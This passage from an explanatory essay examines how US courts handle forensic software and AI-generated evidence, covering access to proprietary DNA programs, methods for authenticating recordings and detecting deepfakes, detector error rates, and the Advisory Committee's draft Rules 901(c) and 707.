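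An explanation can be persuasive but unreliable. In *Marx*, the appeal court accepted the dentists' comparison because the trial judge could follow it himself, though nobody had measured its accuracy.

Testing has its own blind spot, which is the rare fault. The STRmix error found in Queensland affected 15 of about 17,000 calculations in South Australia. The chance that a study of 265 similar samples would include none of the affected kind is:

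(1 − 15 ÷ 17,000)²⁶⁵ ≈ 0.79

Even a good study would therefore probably have missed it. An average error rate also cannot show that someone typed the wrong date in a particular case. In PCAST's terms, testing with known samples can establish foundational validity, while inspecting the settings, inputs and logs helps to establish validity as applied. A defendant needs both, and an interpretable model would make the inspection easier.

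A vendor that forbids outside testing can't justify keeping its code closed by arguing that independent testing is enough. The Champion reports that vendors often prohibit independent review. Cybergenetics says that anyone can try TrueAllele online, but in Chubbs's case it would not give the defense a working copy, which cost $60,000 to license. Its proposed terms for Pickett excluded anyone with an interest in competing software, which would rule out many of the people best able to judge the program.

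Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognize a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases at all. Businesses often sue each other over valuable secrets, and judges manage the risk with protective orders. A defendant facing prison is rarely a competitor, so he has less reason than a rival company to misuse the code. Vendors fear that reviewers will leak it. That fear has some basis, since FST's code was under a protective order and then online about 15 months later. But a judge approved that release, and the code belonged to a public agency whose program was already being phased out.

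Wexler's argument is persuasive against the ruling in Chubbs's case, but abolishing the privilege would not have helped Arteaga, whose obstacle was a police department in another state, or Misra, who faced a prosecutor unwilling to disclose and a presumption that the computer was right. It would also do little for a defendant who cannot pay someone to examine the code. Requiring a particularized need makes this worse, because the defendant needs an expert to explain why an expert should have access. A working copy should therefore come with the basic information that New Jersey now requires, and the court should pay for an expert when the defendant cannot. Rule 707's drafters also treat access for opponents and independent researchers as relevant to reliability.

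One thorough review can serve many defendants. Adams examined FST for a single case, but the medical examiner had used the program in some 1,350. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The bill would have made such reviews routine by stopping companies from using trade secrets to keep evidence from defendants, and by directing NIST to set standards for forensic software and run a testing program. No version reached a vote, and the 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Police departments and laboratories can get part of the same result without Congress by refusing to buy software whose license forbids outside testing.

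## Testing whether a recording is genuine

A defendant who gets a working copy of a program can check how it handled the evidence, but that won't help him if the evidence itself is false. Almost anyone can now use AI to make a deepfake, a realistic but false image, video or audio recording. Someone caught on a genuine recording can also claim that it is a deepfake.

An examiner can expose a fake by finding one detail that couldn't occur in a genuine recording, but finding none doesn't prove that a recording is real, because a careful forger might not have left any. To show that a recording is genuine, she needs evidence of its provenance, meaning where the file came from and how it has changed since.

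### Traces in the file and the device

Phones and cameras store metadata with each recording, such as the date, the device model and the software version. An examiner compares this metadata with the account of whoever supplied the file. A contradiction can be strong evidence that something is wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that the recording is genuine, because free programs can edit metadata. The examiner also looks at how the data are arranged inside the file, because editing programs often arrange them differently than cameras do.

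Compression leaves traces too. To save space, a camera divides a photograph into small blocks, turns each block into a set of numbers, and rounds each number to a multiple of some step. Suppose a camera rounds to multiples of 5, and someone then edits the picture and saves it with a program that rounds to multiples of 3. The numbers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur, although they would in a picture saved only once. If those gaps appear everywhere except in one man's face, someone has probably pasted the face in. But messaging apps also compress pictures again, so gaps across the whole picture show only that it was saved twice.

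Some pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others, in a pattern that differs between cameras but stays nearly the same in every picture from one camera. An examiner can average dozens of pictures from a phone, so that the scenes blur together and the pattern remains, and then look for it in the disputed picture. The examiner needs the phone or many pictures from it, and the method becomes less reliable when an app shrinks the file or the phone processes the image heavily.

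Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner, prefers to examine the device that supposedly made the recording. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, reprinted his argument in the papers for its May meeting. A genuine photograph is stored on a phone among thousands of others, with a file name in sequence and matching entries in the phone's logs. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database doesn't contain it, the screenshot is probably fake.

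A forger can defeat this check by photographing a fake on a monitor, because the result is a real photograph of a false scene. Daniel says an experienced examiner can often spot this. He bases his confidence on more than 16 years of work and gives no error rate. PCAST did not accept experience as a substitute for measurement when fingerprint examiners offered it.

### Watermarks and signed records

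Some AI companies mark what their programs produce. OpenAI added a moving logo to videos made with its Sora generator, but other companies soon offered free tools to remove it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the logo from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots about them. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. When the logo was left on, Grok still failed 30% of the time and ChatGPT 7.5%. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted the test. Chatbots are not forensic tools, but a detective who is short of time might well ask one whether a video is real.

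A watermark is good evidence that AI made a recording, but a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a camera did, since a forger can remove the mark or use a program that never adds one.

Signed provenance records work the other way round, by marking genuine recordings. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes major technology companies, publishes the main standard. In outline, a camera that follows it does this:

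1. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the recording's data. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely.
2. It signs the hash, usually together with details such as the time and the device, using a secret key.
3. Anyone can then use a matching public key to confirm the signature, recalculate the hash and see whether the two agree.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry describing each change.

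A forger who alters the picture can't produce a valid signature without a signing key. A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a consistent date in the metadata, because it depends on mathematics and the secrecy of the key rather than on the forger's carelessness. But it shows only that a certain device or program signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since, and a camera that signs its files would also sign a photograph of a monitor.

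The more immediate problem is that few people use the system. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined C2PA or related efforts, but Daniel wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of photographs offered as evidence carried no provenance data. Until that changes, courts can't treat an unsigned recording as suspicious without also doubting recordings from almost every security camera and phone.

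DNA data files can be forged as well as recordings, and in 2026 researchers reported that a person could alter them without detection. A likelihood ratio from altered data is worthless, however well the software has been validated, and comparing two programs' results on the same file would not reveal the change. Laboratory instruments could digitally sign their files, as cameras do, and laboratories could keep a separate record of each file's hash.

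### How well detectors work

Developers build a deepfake detector by training a neural network on many genuine and fake recordings until it scores the two groups differently. The network may learn the flaws of the generators that made those fakes, or even a difference in how the two groups were compressed. The detector can then miss fakes from a new generator that doesn't have the same flaws.

Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

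*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images collected from social media and from users of a deepfake detection platform. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier laboratory tests. A detector whose AUC fell by half from 0.96 would score 0.48, no better than guessing at random.

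Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). On that paper's set of images chosen because they fool people, the accuracy of the best detectors fell toward chance. In a test by Sumsub, lowering the quality of the files defeated most open-source detectors. Both sources have an interest in the results, since Sumsub sells identity-verification software and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* presents a new detector. But other researchers have also found that detectors do worse in the real world than in the laboratory, including in audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes.

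*Deepfake-Eval-2024* also found that commercial detectors were less accurate than forensic analysts. This is a reason for courts to prefer analysts, but not to trust them completely. Often nobody knows for certain how a recording from social media was made, so someone has to decide which recordings are fake before anyone can score the answers. If that person relies on the same clues as the analysts, the test partly measures agreement between them, as Freeman and Pretty's study of bite marks did.

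### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector flags 95% of fakes and also flags 5% of genuine recordings. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5, or 19. If police run the detector on 10,000 recordings, of which 1% are fake, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine recordings:

chance that a flagged recording is fake = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Five out of six flags are therefore wrong. The same detector is much more useful when a larger share of the recordings is fake.

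| Share of recordings that are fake | Chance that a flagged recording is fake | Chance that an unflagged recording is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

Even if false alarms were cut to 1%, only about 49% of flagged recordings would be fake, assuming that 1% of all recordings are fake. At the same rate of fakes, if a detector were right 89% of the time on both fake and genuine recordings, only about 8% of the recordings it flagged would be fake. An accuracy of 89% is just below the mark that no commercial system reached in the 2024 material.

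Nobody knows what share of the recordings offered in court is fake. The share is surely higher among recordings that somebody has a specific reason to doubt, so a detector is more useful for checking a disputed recording than for screening everything. Vendors often report a score such as "86% likely to be a deepfake", but that figure could be the actual probability only if the vendor had assumed the right share of fakes. According to an article from The Legal Intelligencer, also among the committee's papers, vendors usually give such scores without mentioning other possible causes, such as compression or odd lighting.

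Lawyers can also try several detectors and present only the result that helps their case. If ten detectors each have a 5% false alarm rate and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one flags a genuine recording is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A party that offers one detector's result should have to disclose every detector it tried.

### PCAST's conditions applied to detectors

Deepfake detectors are black boxes, so PCAST's conditions for black-box studies fit them well. It is hard to find a detector that meets all of these conditions for evidence in court.

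The test recordings would have to resemble the evidence. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* comes closer than the laboratory sets, but a fake of a politician on social media may differ greatly from a doctored doorbell video. Researchers could film ordinary scenes with doorbell cameras, phones and police body cameras, make fakes from some of the recordings, and send both the real and the fake ones through the usual messaging apps. They would then know which recordings were genuine.

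They would also have to fix the detector's threshold in advance and report how often it returned no clear answer. AUC doesn't describe performance at any particular threshold, so a court can't derive a false alarm rate from it. As with other forensic software, independent researchers should test the detector on recordings that its developers have never seen.

A validation study of a detector can also become outdated in two ways. The company may update the detector, as with any forensic software, or forgers may switch to a newer generator while the detector stays the same. Examiners of bite marks and fingerprints do not face this second problem, because that evidence does not get harder to judge each year. A 2024 study can establish only how well a detector found the fakes that existed then. A court should therefore ask for a recent test on the generators available when the disputed recording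 appeared.

Forensic analysts need to be tested on the same recordings, without either side telling them what answer it expects. An analyst who has heard that the defendant is good with computers may mistake an ordinary compression trace for a sign of tampering.

### Rule 901's low bar

American courts admit most recordings without any of these tests. Rule 901 requires authentication, but the party offering an item needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what that party says it is. The judge asks whether a reasonable juror could believe that claim, and the jury decides whether it is true. This standard is lower than Rule 702's.

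A witness who knows a person's voice can usually authenticate a recording of it. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia about a settlement, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because a witness recognized the voice. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, objected that a good deepfake fools people who know the voice. He is right that recognition is weak evidence here. If a cloned voice would convince the witness as easily as the real one, her recognition has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

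*Deepfakes in Court* also calls the existing standard low, but argues that judges who understand the technology can manage such disputes under the current rules.

The best-known example of a judge catching a fake is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs, who represented themselves, submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with another exhibit that appeared to show the real Haas. In those two videos, the speaker's voice was monotone, the footage looped, and the mouth did not match the words.

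The metadata also contradicted the plaintiffs' explanation. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but their explanation depended on Apple Intelligence, which requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to EDRM, an organization for legal-technology professionals. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that Kolakowski dismissed the case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in early November.

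Judge Kolakowski identified the fake videos by watching them and checking a phone's model number, without using a detector. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that she lacked the time, money and expertise to test them. Capra called the videos some of the worst deepfakes ever. Cases like this provide very little evidence of how often judges catch convincing deepfakes, just as DNA exonerations can't reveal errors in cases where nobody kept DNA.

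### The informant in Texas

In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government a fabricated recording that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why in the court record. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out only at his sentencing in January 2026. No one has shown that AI made the recording.

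A stricter Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment, because the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to grand juries. Investigators had to test the recording earlier, by asking to examine the device or looking for other evidence that the recorded events had happened. They should have been cautious, because the informant's motives gave them far more reason to doubt this recording than one from a shop's security camera.

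### A survey of 931 judges

A survey made the Texas case widely known among rule-makers. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked every district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and the judges of two specialized courts, whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 said yes, 914 said no and two skipped the question. Ten of the 15 had seen one such challenge. Thirteen of the 15 were district or magistrate judges, and nine of those had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

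The survey suggests that federal judges rarely hear such challenges, but it can't measure how often parties offer fakes. Nobody challenges a deepfake that fools everyone, while a false claim that a genuine video is fake does count as a challenge. The survey would also miss a fake that led to a guilty plea before a judge looked at it. More than half of the judges did not reply, and the survey left out state courts, including the one that handled *Mendones*.

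Even the 15 cases are uncertain. The researchers could trace only four of them, and one of those was a dispute about zooming in on a video that the court had already admitted. Another was the Texas case. The innocent person's court record there contained no ruling about the recording, so a search of court files would not have found the case.

Among judges who had not seen a challenge, 55% of those who answered wanted a rule on deepfakes. Five of the 15 judges who had seen a challenge wanted a rule, but that group is far too small to show that experience changes judges' minds.

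### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been drafting a rule for disputed recordings since 2023, and its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, published the latest version in May (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims that an item is a deepfake must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. If they do, the party offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

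The draft's first step stops a lawyer from demanding proof merely by saying "deepfake". In 82% of the answers from judges who had seen no challenge, the judge said they would require some initial showing anyway. The second step replaces the low bar of Rule 901 with the standard Rule 702 uses for experts. Under the draft's note, a witness who recognizes the voice would not normally be enough.

A detector's flag with a likelihood ratio of 19 makes a recording more likely fake than genuine only if more than 5% of comparable recordings are fake. If the true share is 1%, a flagged recording still has an 84% chance of being genuine. A judge deciding whether to admit a recording should therefore look for further evidence, such as a contradiction in the metadata or proof that the person was elsewhere. But judges are not bound by most evidence rules when making this decision, so a detector that could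 never pass Rule 702 might still influence it.

The draft covers only generative AI, because a wider rule might catch ordinary sharpening filters and transcription software. Forgeries made with conventional editing programs would still be judged by the old low standard. The stricter test would have applied to the Texas recording only if someone had shown that AI produced it. A rule about fabrication by any digital means would avoid arguments about which program the forger used, but judges would then need to distinguish fabrication from routine processing. AI enhancement of the kind that the court rejected in *Puloka* is close to the boundary between the two, although nobody in that case hid the use of AI.

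Capra argued in his memo that the rule was worth proposing because courts were starting to meet the problem and rule-making takes years. A draft published for comment in 2026 could have taken effect no earlier than December 2028. The law professor Edward Cheng thinks the rule is unnecessary because, as fakes become common, jurors will learn to trust recordings less and to ask who supplied them, as they do with spoken testimony. Cheng may be right about the long run, but that would not help defendants whom jurors wrongly convict while they are still learning. General distrust of recordings would also make genuine ones less useful, including to innocent defendants.

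The committee chose to wait. Furman reported that few courts had faced deepfakes, and that the committee would keep a draft ready in case the existing rules proved inadequate. The committee also wanted to hear from technology experts and lawyers at its fall meeting. Lexvisio (2026) gave the meeting date as October 15.

Before the session, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and their defense lawyers, urged the committee to ask whether the draft was necessary and whether companies could work with it (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). The day after the session, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for American courts to establish whether recordings are genuine. OpenAI knows the technology well because it developed Sora, and its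 warning is a reason not to build a rule around detectors. The draft does not depend on detectors, because either side can use evidence of any kind.

Judiciary officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The project also includes draft Rule 707 on machine output.

### Convicting on a fake, or rejecting an alibi

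A court can convict someone because of a fake recording, or reject a genuine recording that would have cleared him. Steps to prevent one of these errors can make the other more common.

The Innocence Project told the committee that someone could alter surveillance footage to put an innocent person at a crime scene, and compared this to planting drugs. Courts that demanded proof against every possible forgery would prevent some such convictions, but they would exclude genuine evidence. In February 2026 New York's highest court ruled 4–3, in *Matter of M.S.*, that a party had not properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The room's furniture matched, but the majority pointed out that forgers usually start from real pictures of real places, and that a man who had held the videos was good with technology.

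The majority was right that matching furniture is now weak evidence. The man's skill is also weak evidence, because modern generators require so little skill. Judge Singas wrote in dissent that the ruling would let any litigant raise the issue by crying "deepfake". Under the draft federal rule, the side objecting to the videos would have had to produce evidence of fabrication before the other side had to prove anything.

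The "liar's dividend" is lawyers' term for the benefit that guilty people get from the mere existence of deepfakes. In an Iowa abuse case, *State v. Amyda*, the defendant said that a video of him was a deepfake but offered no evidence, and the appeals court upheld the video's admission. In Nevada, a man suing a casino relied on a 2.44-second jolt in its footage. The judge rejected the claim after watching the footage and reading statements from the police and a forensic analyst hired by the casino's side.

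The Canadian Judicial Council gives judges similar advice in its guidance on AI and digital evidence, which it updated in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). According to the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee, the Council warns both that courts may accept fakes and that litigants may dismiss genuine recordings as fake (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). The Council cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In the guidance, which is not binding, the Council advises judges to weigh such claims against the rest of the evidence.

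The draft federal rule uses the same "more likely than not" test whether the prosecution or the defense offers the recording. Using one test for both sides is simple, but it fits criminal trials badly. Suppose a defendant offers an alibi video, the prosecution produces some evidence that it is fake, and the judge finds a 40% chance that it is genuine. The judge would have to exclude it. Yet if the jurors saw the video and thought there was a 40% chance that the defendant was elsewhere, they would have to acquit him.

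Suppose the prosecution's whole case is a video with a 60% chance of being genuine. The judge would admit it, and a jury that didn't understand the dispute might convict, even though a 40% chance of forgery is clearly a reasonable doubt.

In criminal cases, it would be better to apply the stricter second step only to the prosecution. The defense would still have to meet the ordinary test of Rule 901, and prosecutors could show the jury why they think an alibi video is fake. Some guilty defendants would take advantage of this, but the government can usually afford an examiner and can prosecute a defendant who submits a forgery. The change would depart from the committee's usual practice, since Rule 702 applies equally to both sides' experts.

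A defendant also needs the original recording. Someone in jail can't preserve his own phone, and a shop's camera system may record over the footage that would clear him. If police copy the recording from the device early, note its hash and keep the device, an examiner for either side can later check the logs, the metadata and the sensor pattern. A copy that has passed through several messaging apps preserves very little of this information.

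## Rules for AI evidence, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied how judges should decide whether a disputed recording is genuine, and whether an AI program's output, such as a face match, is correct when a party openly offers it as evidence. The committee drafted Rule 901(c) to deal with deepfakes and Rule 707 to deal with AI output that a party offers without an expert.

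### The gap in Rule 702

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. If a DNA analyst relies on a program, the judge can examine the program as part of the analyst's method. But if a police officer with no software expertise types in a question and reads the printed answer to the jury, he is not testifying as an expert, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". A party may not even need a witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate a machine's record.

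The rule that does apply, Rule 901(b)(9), is weak. A party can authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", but the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could believe this.

According to an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. A judge might exclude this evidence under Rule 701, which stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialized knowledge. The officer could reply that he is only reporting what the machine printed, not giving an opinion. The rule against hearsay normally stops a witness from repeating what somebody else said out of court, but it covers only statements by people.

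Jeffrey Bellin, the Vanderbilt law professor who wrote the abstract, would close the gap by treating AI statements as hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies. The committee thinks hearsay law fits badly because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's change would probably keep out the ChatGPT accusation. It would help less with a face-search program, because many of the exceptions rest on reasons to trust a person, such as a patient's wish to get the right treatment. Those exceptions don't prompt a judge to ask how often the program matches the wrong person.

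### From publication to redraft

The committee agreed in November 2024 to draft the two rules. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of evidence the second rule might cover. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment on Rule 707, according to the news site PYMNTS. The Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal court rules, approved this on June 10, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported.

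The published draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness, the machine's output had to meet that rule's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The committee counted 59 written comments by the deadline, and its agenda book for the May meeting gives a total of more than 70. Of the 59, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee also held two hearings. Several of the five witnesses at the first had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

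Many critics thought that "machine-generated" was too broad because, read literally, it could include faxes and emails. Others could not tell which instruments counted as simple. The most serious complaint was that the rule might encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, the practice it was meant to control, by setting out a way to do so.

Capra prepared three new versions for the committee's meeting on May 7, 2026:

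- Under Version One, a party would always need an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable.
- Under Version Two, a party would ordinarily need an expert for this, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- Under Version Three, a party would need an expert before the judge and again before the jury.

The committee preferred Version Two. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss it with outside specialists in the fall and not to publish it yet. The changes were large enough that any new version would need another round of public comment.

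### What the redraft requires

Under the redraft, a party offering AI output without an expert witness must show the judge that the output meets Rule 702's conditions for expert testimony, including the 2023 amendment's wording on overstatement.

To meet them, the party must ordinarily provide an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee's note gives "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate as examples of other proof that might be enough. Andrea Roth, whose work on machine testimony influenced the drafting, read "provide" as allowing an expert to give the explanation in a written statement.

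The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice so that it has time to respond. Under the note, the party may then present the output to the jury without expert testimony. The opponent can challenge the output with studies, its own expert, or inconsistent answers the same program gave on other occasions. Phillip Mendoza's lawyer could have made the last kind of challenge with the two Cybercheck reports, which gave different dates but identical times.

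Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Version Three would have solved this problem, but it would also have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. For prosecution evidence in criminal trials, Version Three would be an improvement, because the government usually has an analyst who can testify, and jurors may otherwise see a percentage on a printout with nobody to explain what it measures. A defendant who wants to offer a program's output may be unable to pay for an expert at trial, so the flexible version is fairer to defendants.

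The redraft exempts facts of which a court may take judicial notice, which means accepting them without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps, which courts already accept this way.

The redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines, in words from a 2020 federal statute, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals people have set. This definition probably includes a program that classifies a bang as gunfire, and probably excludes an accounting system like Horizon, whose faults helped convict hundreds of innocent people in Britain. It is less clear whether DNA software that calculates a likelihood ratio from written rules qualifies, although Law360 had used that kind of program as its example in 2024. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions", according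 to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording fits the problem better, because a wrong conclusion is equally dangerous to a defendant whether or not the program counts as AI.

### How a judge would test the output

In its note to the redraft, the committee lists several questions for judges, beginning with whether the program's training data represent the population involved in the case. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose 90% of the strangers' photographs used to test a face-matching program come from one ethnic group and 10% from another. The program wrongly matches 0.5% of pairs in the first group and 5.5% in the second:

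average false positive rate = (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 5.5%) = 1%

If the program finds 95% of true matches in both groups, its average false match rate of 1% suggests a likelihood ratio of 95. For a defendant from the second group, where the false match rate is 5.5%, the ratio is only about 17. Developers often cause such a gap by training the program on too few people from the second group, and can then hide it by testing on too few of them.

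The judge should also ask whether anyone has validated the program in circumstances similar to the case. This is close to PCAST's requirement that test samples resemble the evidence. The question would count against a program that researchers had tested on passport photographs and police had used on dark video. The general dangers of AI that the committee mentions include "function creep", the use of a program for a purpose its makers did not intend. Chicago prosecutors did this when they used a ShotSpotter alert to argue that Michael Williams had fired inside his car.

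Another question is what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Cybercheck would have failed this test because it did not save the data behind its reports.

The committee wants judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it, for example through research licenses that are "meaningfully available". A license that bars anyone with an interest in competing software, as Cybergenetics once proposed for TrueAllele, would be unlikely to meet that description. The opposing party should also receive information comparable to what a party must disclose about a human expert.

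The committee does not tell judges to obtain the false positive rate, the figure missing from the bite-mark and hair trials. It refers twice to a "low" rate of error without defining it. Even a rate of one in a million can produce several false matches in a search of a large face database. The note should direct judges to ask for the false positive rate on evidence like that in the case, the number of tests used to calculate it and, for a database search, the number of comparisons made.

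### Models that nobody can explain

Some programs reach results that nobody can explain. Under the note, the judge should usually find that the party offering such a result has not shown its method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how the program was trained and by proving, for example with validation studies, that the program makes few errors.

This is a sensible compromise between demanding explanations and relying on tests. It allows a very accurate face-matching program that no one can interpret, as long as someone has measured its errors. It also means that results from an unexplainable program should almost never reach the jury without an expert.

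However, the committee describes such programs inaccurately when it writes that the machine "has developed the ability to program itself". A neural network's developers choose the data and the training procedure, so they can disclose both, along with how they tested the network, even if they can't say why it gave a particular answer. A judge who believed that the machine had programmed itself might excuse a company from providing records it has.

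The committee compares unexplainable programs to witnesses who rely on experience and must explain how it led to their conclusions. The forensic dentists in *Marx* could easily explain theirs, so judges should give more weight to the validation studies than to the explanation.

### The old failures and the new draft

The redraft deals with some of the problems that DNA testing exposed in older forensic methods much better than others.

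| What went wrong before | What the redraft offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had measured how often the method gave a false match | Validation in similar circumstances, and evaluation by outsiders | Any duty to report the false positive rate |
| Experts and prosecutors overstated the results | The output must reflect a reliable application of the method | Control over what prosecutors say about it |
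| Examiners knew which answer the police expected | Nothing specific | The person who picks the image or the settings |
| Courts relied on earlier decisions | A separate showing of reliability in each case | Tools that courts exempt through judicial notice |
| Defendants lacked money, experts and information | Notice, information and access to the system | Money for an expert |
| Nobody routinely reviewed old cases | Nothing | Reviews after a program proves faulty |

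The committee also recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machines make errors and that evidence isn't necessarily reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning might stop some jurors from treating a program as infallible, but it gives them no way to judge how wrong a particular program might be.

Roth predicts that courts will gradually agree on which technologies qualify for the judicial notice exemption. This will save everyone time if they rely on good evidence. But one judge could take notice of a tool after a weak challenge, and others could cite that decision, as they did with bite marks after the Bundy case. A judge should take notice only of a particular use of a particular tool. Evidence that Google Maps measures distances well does not establish that it can show where a phone was on the night of a murder.

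Like Rule 702, the draft covers only what a party offers as evidence, so it would not apply to a face search that police used only to find a suspect. It also would not help a defendant who pleads guilty before a judge examines the evidence.

### For and against the rule

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. At the May meeting its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that AI evidence offered without an expert was a problem that had not yet arisen in court. She argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also worried that the rule would cover familiar technologies that combine AI with other software, and said judicial notice was too subjective to exempt them reliably. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Department believed Rule 702 already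 covers AI evidence.

Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, replied that her colleagues already see such evidence. She said that a program police use only to copy a seized phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that then searches the copy for patterns or works out who is connected to whom is doing an expert's job. Roth agreed, and said that a judge today could admit the tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

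The two sides disagree about how often lawyers offer AI output without an expert, which nobody has measured. A search of court decisions would miss most examples, because judges have no reason to write about evidence that nobody objected to. The Justice Department could help settle the question by counting how often its own prosecutors do this.

One hearing witness wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines instead of borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses", according to testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Capra objected that a judge would then have to apply one set of rules when an expert relied on a program and another when the expert didn't. His objection is sound, but the committee could achieve much of the benefit by discussing training data and version numbers in its note.

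The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to Lexvisio. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy center that promotes free enterprise, praised the rule's goals but urged the committee to reject it, arguing that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. These objections conflict to some extent, because a redundant rule would be unlikely to make matters worse.

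The Foundation was commenting on the published draft, which did not say that a party normally needs an expert. The redraft does, which addresses much of the objection. Roth replied that the law already lets parties offer AI output without an expert, so the rule would add conditions to that practice.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 in a letter of February 4, 2026. It argued that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, and that without the rule parties could use AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts (American College of Trial Lawyers, *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). This is the strongest reason for the rule, because without it a party with a weak program might do better to offer the program's output without an expert.

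### The October meeting

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026. It had planned two morning panels, one of AI specialists and one of criminal and civil lawyers, followed by its own discussion of Rule 707 and Rule 901(c).

The committee's account of a fall meeting normally appears with the papers for the Standing Committee's next session, which PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists for January 5, 2027. The clearest public sign of the project's direction is Law360's report that officials are moving toward shelving it because of worries about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

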